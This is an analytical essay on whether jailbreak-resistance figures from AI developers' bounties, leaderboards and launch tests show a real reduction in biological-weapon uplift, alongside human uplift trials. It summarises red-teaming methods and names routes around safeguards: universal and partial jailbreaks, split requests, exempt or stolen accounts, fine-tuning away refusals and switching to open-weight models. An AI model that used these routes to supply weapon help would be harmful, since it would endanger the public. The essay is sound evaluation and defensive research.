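# Why jailbreak resistance figures may not measure reduction in biological uplift

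## Biological uplift, AI safeguards and the gap between two measurements

Biological uplift is how much an AI model improves a person's ability to obtain or make a biological weapon, compared with what they could do without it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods and help troubleshoot experiments, which makes them useful to biologists and potentially to someone planning an attack. Their developers add safeguards to withhold the dangerous part of that help, and publish figures for how well the safeguards resist attempts to get past them. Companies often offer these figures as evidence that their models will not help anyone make a weapon. But the figures describe only the safeguards, so drawing a conclusion about attackers from them requires several assumptions, some much better supported than others.

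### Uplift and the focus on novices

Uplift is a comparison, so it needs a baseline. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook. A table of company thresholds in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) shows that developers have picked different baselines. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's baseline was the online resources available in 2023, OpenAI's was the tools available in 2021, and Amazon's was the research and tools the public can get now.

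Measuring uplift against the resources available in a fixed year keeps the baseline constant. If the baseline instead rises as public resources improve, a new model can look harmless by comparison even while the total help available keeps growing. However, a fixed baseline becomes outdated. If a rival model already gives the same help for free, that help still counts as uplift against a 2023 baseline but not against a present-day one.

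The companies word their thresholds differently, but the Frontier Model Forum found nearly the same concern in all of them, namely whether a model can significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. Such people are usually called novices, which is slightly misleading, since Anthropic's novice has a basic background in science or engineering, some funding and up to a year of time, but no specialist expertise.

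The case for worrying most about novices is that many people have a little scientific training, far fewer have the specialised knowledge a weapon requires, and a chatbot can easily supply knowledge. A decent counterargument is that a novice needs a great deal of help to become dangerous, whereas a trained biologist may need only a little, so the first people a model makes dangerous may not be novices. Developers partly accept this. The threat model in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the release, includes a second pathway in which the model helps experts. Still, as of May 2025 the industry's only full consensus concerned low-skilled actors.

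The shared threshold depends on what counts as "significant" help, which nobody has defined, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that developers have to decide this for themselves. It also cautioned that information alone may not be enough, since an attacker still needs laboratory space and materials. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes those physical barriers as real but "not absolute".

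### How the safeguards work

The oldest layer is refusal training. Developers show the model examples of the behaviour they want, including polite refusals of dangerous requests, or reward the answers that human raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) explains that this method changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge largely intact. The right prompt can therefore still bring that knowledge out.

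A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to answer requests its safeguards should refuse. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful questions in a domain, which makes it far more useful to someone with a long project. Anthropic wrote in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that many effective universal jailbreaks were already public and could defeat the refusals of most models at the time.

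That is the main reason for adding a second layer, the classifier guard, a separate system that reads a model's inputs and outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company built its own. Staff first wrote a set of rules, which they called a constitution, sorting uses of the model into prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but close to the threat. They then used the constitution to generate artificial prompts and answers in each category, and trained language models on these to tell the categories apart.

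OpenAI structured its safeguards differently for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. A fast classifier first flags anything related to biology, and a slower reasoning model then assigns the answer to a risk category and allows or blocks it. OpenAI also scans conversations for misuse and bans accounts.

Deciding which biology queries to block is hard because much of the same work can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, and sent each blocked request to Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut these diversions by about 85% in testing by letting more benign questions through, while requests in areas such as virology still went to the weaker model. Anthropic also vets organisations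 with a legitimate need and exempts approved users from the classifier guards altogether.

Companies look for weaknesses in their safeguards by red-teaming, which means paying or inviting people to try to defeat them. A jailbreak resistance figure is any published number for how hard a model's safeguards are to get past. Most of these figures come from red-teaming or automated versions of it.

These layers depend on the developer controlling the model. The developer of a closed-weight model has that control because the weights, the model's numerical parameters, stay on its servers, and users send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer can put a classifier guard between users and the model, and close the accounts of users who misuse it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run the model privately and modify it. Its developer can train it to refuse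 harmful requests, but cannot make anyone run a classifier guard alongside it and cannot recall downloaded copies.

Modification usually means fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Developers use it to teach refusals, and other people can use it to remove them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier work and reported that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid existing techniques for making open models resist tampering. It also put open-weight models only six to twelve months behind closed ones in capability. Closed models can sometimes be modified too, since some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, though they check the training data.

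### The precautionary decisions of 2025

AI companies introduced enhanced biological safeguards within a few months of each other, and neither of the two that went first had shown that its model was dangerous.

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a package of classifier guards, monitoring and tighter security against theft of the weights. Its policy required the package for any model able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had that ability, but the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some stand-in tasks, and some outside testers had found it different in kind from anything they had tried before. On that evidence, Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for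 the stronger protections. It added that it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model fell short of the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model of the same generation, stayed under the older, lighter standard.

OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025, a month after warning that its coming models would probably reach the level it calls "High" in biology. It treated ChatGPT Agent as High while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that, although each new model had improved only a little on the last, these small improvements could together bring a model over the threshold without any one of them looking decisive. The *GPT-5* system card repeats the classification and the caveat for that model's reasoning version. O'Brien and colleagues quote a similar warning from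 Google DeepMind that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the following months could reach DeepMind's own critical level for helping novices.

The companies installed the safeguards before they had established the size of the danger. This seems a sensible precaution, because waiting for proof would have meant waiting for harm to occur. But it left no agreed baseline for uplift, so there was no firm basis for claiming that the safeguards had removed most of it.

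The danger has since become harder to doubt. By August 2026, Anthropic was writing that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. The size of that uplift remained unclear. In its February 2026 Risk Report, which covered earlier models, Anthropic had explained why it is hard to judge from strong test scores how much a model would help with a real project lasting months. Attackers' skills are unknown, experts disagree about how much hands-on know-how matters, and testers have to substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones.

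### What a jailbreak figure measures, and what it stands in for

The Frontier Model Forum divides biological safety evaluations into tests of the AI system, such as benchmarks and red-teaming, and controlled studies of people. The controlled studies compare what people achieve with the model against what they achieve with other resources, such as an internet search. Jailbreak resistance figures come from tests of the system, so they do not directly measure uplift, which is a change in what people can achieve.

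One published figure makes the difference concrete. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company reports that its first classifier guards cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. That is a large improvement, and it is a statement about attempts in a test. To see what it leaves out, take one would-be attacker and write:

- *p*₀ for the chance that this person succeeds with no AI model at all;
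- *p*₁ for the chance with an unguarded model;
- *p*₂ for the chance once that model has its safeguards, with the person free to look for help elsewhere.

The unguarded model's uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀, and the safeguards remove *p*₁ − *p*₂ of it. The 4.4% figure is none of these quantities. Even unbreakable safeguards would lower *p*₂ only to the level of the person's next best option, and if that option is another capable model, *p*₂ could be well above *p*₀.

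A success rate per attempt also doesn't translate directly into a success rate per attacker. Suppose every attempt has an independent 4.4% chance of working. An attacker who needs a single answer and can try 20 times will get it about 59% of the time. If the attacker instead needs 20 different answers and has one try at each, the chance of getting them all is less than one in a billion billion billion. Real attempts are not independent, because a universal jailbreak tends to keep working once found, so these figures are not forecasts. But a safeguard that fails on 4.4% of attempts could be nearly useless or nearly perfect, depending on what the attacker needs.

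A jailbreak resistance figure is therefore a proxy for the reduction in biological uplift, which cannot be observed directly. Nobody can ethically run an experiment to measure that reduction, biological attacks are too rare to supply statistics, and Anthropic stated that the risk "cannot be quantified" on solid real-world numbers. A proxy may be the best evidence available, but its value depends on the assumptions that connect it to the actual reduction in uplift.

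Anthropic links jailbreak resistance to reduced uplift mainly by assuming that an attacker needs detailed guidance over weeks or months, and so needs a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities mostly intact. If so, making such jailbreaks scarce should make attacks harder. Anthropic designed its protections around that assumption and said they do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or the extraction of single, commonly available facts. OpenAI similarly claimed only that users cannot cause severe harm "via the pathways described in our threat model". A better jailbreak resistance figure may make no difference to an attacker who takes another route.

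The proxy can mislead in the reassuring direction or the alarming one. A red-teamer who extracts a correct answer has beaten the safeguard, but a novice holding the same answer may still fail at the bench, in which case the breach looks worse in the test than it would be in the world. The more worrying error is a figure that improves while attackers get the same help by other means. Published figures mostly test the direct threat path, a universal jailbreak of the guarded model. The main routes that they leave wholly or partly untested are these:

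- A jailbreak that works on only a few questions, or yields incomplete answers, may still supply the piece a person lacked.
- Split requests pursue a harmful project through many questions that each look harmless, sometimes across several sessions or accounts.
- Exempt accounts, stolen credentials and services that run without the classifier guard give access to the model with less protection than the tests assumed.
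- Fine-tuning can strip out refusals, through a developer's own service or on a private copy of the weights.
- Substitution takes a blocked user to an open-weight model, or to a company with weaker safeguards.

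## How jailbreak resistance figures are produced

Jailbreak resistance figures include hours of testing, discovery rates, prices and percentages. The same model can look strong on one measure and weak on another, mostly because the testers counted different things as a success.

### Hours of red-teaming

The best-known early figure appeared in January 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues) describes an attempt to break a prototype of Anthropic's classifier guards. The researchers invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to report security flaws), and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten, but none of them found one.

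The team estimated the testers' hours rather than timing them directly. Usage logs, calibrated with participants' own reports, gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. "Thousands of hours" is therefore a fair description, but the exact number is uncertain.

Anthropic required ten answers because it assumed that an attacker needs sustained, detailed help. Sharma and colleagues added that the help must be reliable, because non-experts cannot check scientific claims. The headline result of "no universal jailbreak" depends on this assumption, since a jailbreak that obtains only some of the ten answers does not count against it.

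Grading is automatic. A model without safeguards answers each question several times, and software turns the details in its answers into a checklist, or rubric. A grader model then counts how many of those details a jailbroken answer contains, and the usual pass mark is half the unguarded model's score. The company therefore does not need scientists to read thousands of answers, but a pass shows only that an answer agrees with the unguarded model, which may itself be wrong. The pass mark also changes as models improve, and half the details in a strong model's answers could be more dangerous than all the details in a weaker model's.

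The result depended on the pass mark. No tester answered all ten questions when answers needed half the detail to pass, and none answered more than six when they needed roughly full detail. A tester could in principle have obtained complete answers to six questions about weapons of mass destruction without changing the headline result.

Sharma and colleagues left out of the count one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak, because it resulted from a fault in how Anthropic had installed the guard. That is reasonable for judging the classifiers, but the difference would not matter to an attacker.

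The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. One of those later versions produced the results that made classifier guards look practical. It added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals on real traffic, and it produced the fall from 86% to 4.4% described in the previous section. But that version was evaluated with an automated test about chemical weapons, and the 405 testers never attacked it.

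Anthropic then ran a public challenge against another early version, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 testers who passed the first question, four answered all eight. The fastest of the four took an estimated 33 hours, and their average was 50. That average leaves out the time spent by the other 335 testers, so it understates the total effort per successful jailbreak. But the testers also had help that a real attacker would lack, because they saw how the grader scored their answers. The sixth question took at least 40 rounds of this feedback.

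The pass marks were uneven as well. Testers needed 4 points on each of two questions, but the unguarded model averaged 9.6 on one and 4.4 on the other. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers it later deployed might be easier to beat than the ones tested, because they were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms. It also acknowledged that an attacker's questions might be easier to get answered than the eight in the challenge, and that jailbreakers would learn.

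### Discovery rates

A year later, the company compared four classifier systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Bounty hunters attacked the systems, again using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half of the unguarded model's rubric score. They calculated a discovery rate by dividing that count by the number of queries the bounty hunters sent.

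| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier guard, reading inputs and outputs separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0–3.2 | 4 |
| Guard reading outputs together with inputs | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1–3.2 | 1 |
| Two-stage guard with a cheap first filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3–2.1 | 0 |
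| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01–2.8 | 0 |

The counts come from Cunningham and colleagues. The intervals, which overlap heavily, come from a standard calculation for rare events that treats each find as independent. The second system had 2 finds to the first's 13, but it faced only a third as many queries. If the two were equally robust, the second would do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. For the production version, which had one find, the equivalent probability is about one in seven.

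Anthropic also changed the test before trying the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with their rubrics, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The practice questions should have made testers more likely to find successful attacks, but the lower pay for partial answers gave them less reason to submit an attack that answered six of the eight questions, which would still have counted as a high-risk vulnerability. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

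The newer systems are probably better than the earlier guard. They target weaknesses that testers had found in it, and an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming on the production version uncovered one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours of work to find. But the size of the improvement is much less certain than a rate of "0.00505 per thousand queries" would suggest.

Cunningham and colleagues also report a flag rate of 0.05%, the share of queries that the production version would have refused in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This rate measures inconvenience to users and has to be low for a company to keep the guard switched on. It doesn't measure how many flagged queries were malicious or how many malicious queries went through.

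### What it means to find nothing

No bounty hunter got all eight answers out of the production version in 1,736 hours of testing. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*), which drops to 5% when *rT* is about 3. The result therefore counts against any rate above roughly one jailbreak per 580 hours, but is compatible with lower rates. At one per 580 hours, a hundred hobbyists each testing for ten hours would find one or two on average. The 4,720 hours from 2025 give a tighter bound of about one per 1,570 hours, but for a prototype that refused too much.

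The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of this calculation. Testers learn from their failures, reuse partly successful attempts and borrow each other's ideas, so the 198,000 queries are far from independent. Many were probably small variations on an approach that was never going to succeed. The true uncertainty is therefore wider than the intervals in the table. How long the most capable person would take also matters more than how long the average tester would take, because once someone finds a universal jailbreak and posts it, anyone can use it.

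Jailbreak resistance figures therefore depend heavily on who the testers are. Bounty hunters sent the two-stage guard 569,000 queries and never got all eight answers. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

Other professional testers have had similar success. Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* covered two years of testing with most of the leading companies. Davies reported that the team had found universal jailbreaks in every frontier system it tried, although developers had made them significantly harder to find. The talk's examples were ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, so it predates the strongest current safeguards.

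In a more recent case, from cybersecurity, Anthropic ran a bounty on Claude Fable 5 before releasing it. The bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, it found no universal jailbreaks and only two that worked on particular tasks. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and users worldwide did not regain access until 1 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. That jailbreak may not have been universal, in which case the bounty's main finding was correct, but the bounty gave little warning of it.

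Bounty payments affect who takes part and what they look for. Anthropic's 2025 bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000, and the company calculated that a skilled tester who needs 50 hours to find a top-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. That figure leaves out the risk of failure. In the public challenge, only about 1% of the 339 people who passed the first question reached the end, and at those odds the expected value of the top prize is roughly $300. Many of them probably gave up early, so a serious tester's odds are better, but perhaps not good enough to attract every expert. Payouts also rise with the number of questions answered, so the bounties are a decent source of information about universal jailbreaks but a poor one about narrow jailbreaks.

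Despite its own results, Anthropic still expected some jailbreaks. In 2025 it forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and it relied on its bounty and monitoring to catch them quickly. Red-teaming exercises of the kind described here could not have tested that forecast.

### Cost per jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated the cost of jailbreaking flagship models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,500 attacks on these models, each combining known techniques, most of them public. Software generated 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

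Each attack had to pass three rounds in a domain, with 8 harmful requests in the first, 24 in the second and 72 in the third. It counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the final 72 in any one domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Anthropic's standard, by contrast, used far fewer questions, required an answer to every one, and mixed several kinds of weapon.

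The price is an estimate of what an attacker would spend on model usage before finding one universal jailbreak. Roughly, it is

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack.

The hypothetical attacker tries each attack on eight requests, discards any that fail on more than half, and runs each remaining attack about a hundred times to confirm that it works. A correction keeps near-identical jailbreaks from counting as separate discoveries.

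By this method, a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for SpaceX's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, and the expert's smaller set included 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither set included any for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the prices, because it stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions widely. The prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and they depend heavily on how the attacker works. Without the quick screening step, the median price across domains rises from $164 to $925 for Grok and from $393 to about $3,300 for Gemini.

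The headline prices are misleading for biology, though. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, including Grok and Gemini. The cheap jailbreaks came from the other four domains. Even the expert found none for biology on Grok 4.5, after finding ten on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. The results do not support the conclusion that $58 buys help with a biological weapon, though a reader could easily draw it from FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which presents the prices as the cost of getting help with "chemical, biological, or cyber attacks".

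This is probably because companies have built their strongest filters around biology. When the testers sent Gemini harmful requests without a jailbreak, its service blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model could answer, and under 3% in every other domain.

Human labellers checked the automatic grader and found that it had missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks in their sample, its worst result in any domain. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a biology jailbreak that always worked would score 67% and fall short of the 75% cut-off. The misses are probably less evenly spread than that, because the grader also missed 27% in explosives, where many attacks still met the cut-off, and it did detect the ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, finding no jailbreaks is weaker evidence of resistance in biology than in cyber, where the grader missed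 only 11%.

Where the search found nothing, Timm and colleagues give a minimum price of about $14,200, based on the same kind of reasoning as the 580 hours above. The figure is identical for Fable 5 and for biology on Grok 4.5, so it reflects how hard FAR.AI searched and can't be used to rank the models that passed.

FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to a model's responses, because they would have cost too much to run on this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to fail, so the omission matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with clean results. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. FAR.AI calls it a minimal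 standard, meaning that passing guarantees little, although failing is a serious problem. FAR.AI did not check whether the jailbroken answers were accurate or how much they would help anyone.

Fable 5's result is also out of date, because FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July, before Anthropic loosened its biology blocks. The version with looser blocks may be just as hard to jailbreak, but the July test can't show whether it is.

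### Figures at launch

When companies release a model, they often publish the percentage of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts that its safeguards stop. These tests are inexpensive to run and easy to repeat. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions past its classifier guard, which blocked 99.7% of them. The guard also blocked 98.3% of attacks saved from earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming.

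A low block rate does not always mean the guard failed. The same guard blocked only 64.6% of the questions in one public biology benchmark and 72.3% in another, but Anthropic had not aimed for 100% because both benchmarks deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions.

Developers can also raise resistance figures by training on attacks they already know, which makes a high percentage less reassuring. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of jailbreaks from the first half of its red-teaming data. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, and building the new classifier took well under an hour. Patching weaknesses this quickly helps defenders, but the second half came from the same red-teaming exercise, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop attackers with new ideas. Anthropic expected some future attacks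 to get around such patches entirely.

Jailbreak resistance figures depend heavily on the collection of attacks used, as OpenAI's recent results show. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol is one of the two models that FAR.AI failed to break in any domain, including cyber. Both results can be true, because OpenAI's number seems to describe the model's own refusals without the classifiers around it, and its collection may well consist of attacks that OpenAI kept because they had worked before. But if a reader saw only one of these results, their opinion of the model would depend heavily on which one. The system card for GPT-6 Astra supports its claim of greater robustness partly with regression tests, which rerun jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and partly with new automated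 red-teaming.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 using fixed attacks. SC Media reported that Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could back up and try again when safeguards blocked it, succeeded on 56.6% of offensive cyber tasks against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% against Fable 5. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyber operations. Even so, the gap between the two tests of Opus 4.8 suggests that leaving out adaptive attacks can make a large difference to the results.

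All of these recent launch figures concern cyber attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, published in June, has a section on attempts by the UK AI Security Institute, bounty hunters and Anthropic's own staff to break the cybersecurity safeguards, but no matching section for biology. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, has the same gap. The omission matters because the June card also states that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers in chemistry and biology, and Fable 5.1 kept the same biological safeguards. Anthropic may have good reasons for the omission, since it was blocking nearly all biology at launch and detailed results could help attackers. Its most detailed red-teaming figures touching on biology are therefore still those from January 2026, for a guard on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

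The September card does say that Anthropic had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, again in cybersecurity. The term comes from a draft framework that Anthropic published after the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5. The framework rates each jailbreak on four scales: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily someone could find it. The ratings are added up to give a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Staff can raise the level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but cannot lower it.

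A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do gets a 0, however many tasks it works on. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have received a serious rating, but one that finds it today gets a 0 because every security scanner already detects it.

This comes closer to measuring uplift than the other figures do, because it rates what an attacker gains over the help already available. But it is only a draft and covers only cybersecurity. A biological version would need an estimate of how much closer a set of jailbroken answers brings someone to a weapon, which a rubric score cannot provide.

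## How biological uplift is measured

Measuring how much a model's answers help someone progress toward a biological weapon requires studying people as well as models. Uplift trials compare people who can use a model with people who have only the internet. Both groups do stand-in tasks, such as writing plans, answering biology questions or doing harmless laboratory work.

### The share of uplift that safeguards remove

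Two groups are enough to measure a model's uplift, but measuring how much of it the safeguards remove takes a third. For any given task, write:

- *S*₀ for the score of people without the model;
- *S*₁ for the score of people with an unguarded version of it;
- *S*g for the score of people with the guarded version.

The uplift is *S*₁ − *S*₀, and the safeguards remove this share of it:

share removed = (*S*₁ − *S*g) / (*S*₁ − *S*₀).

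If people score 20% without the model, 60% with the unguarded version and 30% with the guarded one, the safeguards have removed three quarters of the uplift. These scores are proxies for *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the real chances of success from the first section, which nobody can observe. The guarded score, *S*g, is a fair proxy for *p*₂ only if participants are allowed to look for help elsewhere, as an attacker would.

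A jailbreak resistance figure does not give any of these scores. *S*₀ comes from people who do not use the model. *S*₁ depends on what people manage to do with the unguarded model's answers, which the rubrics in jailbreak tests do not assess. A guard on a harmless model could therefore have the same figure as a guard on a very dangerous one. *S*g probably rises when more jailbreaks get past the guard, but it also depends on whether blocked users give up, make do with a partial answer or find the information somewhere else. So Anthropic's cut of about 95% in successful jailbreaks does not mean that uplift fell by 95%.

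The share of uplift removed can mislead when reported alone, even if it is calculated correctly. Safeguards that remove 90% of a large uplift may leave more uplift than safeguards that remove half of a small one, so the remaining uplift, *S*g − *S*₀, also matters.

### Plans and benchmark answers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives two of the three scores for a trial of attack planning. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. The control group, which could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, scored 25%. The other participants used models with their safeguards removed. Those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the control score.

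Anthropic had set 2.8 times uplift as the threshold for its stronger protections. With a control score of 25%, the group using Opus 4 would have needed about 70% to reach it. That group scored 63%, and Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points either side, so the trial could not settle whether Opus 4 reached the threshold. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because a ratio depends heavily on how hard the task is for the control group. A control score of 25% caps the possible uplift at four times. If the control group had scored 10%, the same 63% would have counted as more than sixfold uplift.

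Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so the 63% score cannot be a chance of success. A rubric adds up marks for the parts of a plan, but a real project can fail because of one bad part. If a project has 20 independent steps, all essential, someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it about 12% of the time. At 95% per step, the overall chance rises to about 36%. A small gain in a planning score could therefore mean a large increase in danger, or none if one fatal mistake remains.

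The Risk Report gives no matching score for people using Claude with its safeguards on. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning both the standard models and versions without safeguards, which could have provided a comparison, but Anthropic summarises the exercise in one qualitative verdict per model. The verdict for Opus 4 was that it substantially increased risk in parts of the process but made errors that would still stop many people.

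The planning trial also covers only older models. Anthropic reported the Opus 4 result instead of one for Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, because it reserved these expensive trials for models that might not need the stronger protections. That is a reasonable way to decide which protections to apply, but it leaves *S*₁ unknown for the models that most need them. Anthropic has also tested some newer models on planning tasks with PhD-level biologists, who likewise did better with the models than with the internet alone.

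Benchmark questions have definite answers, so they are easier to grade than plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Ten participants, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English or psychology, answered written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one coding task each.

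In the headline result, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure appears to be an odds ratio, which slightly exaggerates the difference. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase, which is still a large effect.

Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to an hour and a half, so the comparison favours the novices. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that participants were not using the models as well as they could have.

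On one long virology task, people with models did no better than people without them (53% against 58%). Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the advantage of having a model. The task had few participants and some grading problems, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, the result of an uplift study can depend on what the control group is given.

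The models in this study had safeguards, so the 17% is closer to *S*g than to *S*₁. Even with the safeguards, the models provided about 12 percentage points of uplift on these questions. The study had no group using unguarded models, so we can't tell what share this was of the uplift they would have provided.

Zhang and colleagues drew a much stronger conclusion about safeguards, stating in their abstract that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" obtaining sensitive information. The listed questions that participants answered after each task invited general comments, including about times when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but did not ask about safeguards. A language model then searched the comments for signs of trouble with refusals, and the 89.6% are the participants whose comments contained none. Some of them may have met refusals and not thought them worth mentioning.

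The published percentages from the coding also fit a total of 77 people with model access, although the whole study had only 57 participants, so they probably count some people more than once. The language model that did the coding applied the label "LLM refusal" to 22% of the control group, who had no model that could refuse them. Either the coding was unreliable or the label doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

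The low rate of complaints suggests that safeguards rarely interfered with these questions. But a safeguard does not need to block all of them, and Anthropic designed its own to let many public benchmark questions through. The study is therefore better evidence that models help novices answer hard biology questions than that safeguards fail against attackers.

### Laboratory work

A good plan or a correct answer is of little use to someone who cannot do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of practical work so far. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on biology, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

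Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using harmless materials. Staff gave them a goal for each task but no instructions, and participants chose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. Judges did not know who had used a model. Those who used models could choose among the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, so the trial measured *S*₀ and something close to *S*₁.

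Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance, but it shows how the formula for the share of uplift removed can give a meaningless result. If 6% of a third group with guarded models had completed the tasks, the formula would give a 57% reduction in uplift, even though the trial had found no uplift to remove.

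Active Site wrote in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the result "gives us some confidence there was not a large effect". How much confidence depends on what counts as large, because the 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with a model to the rate without one runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model, the top of that range would mean that about 17% succeed with one. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial around much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

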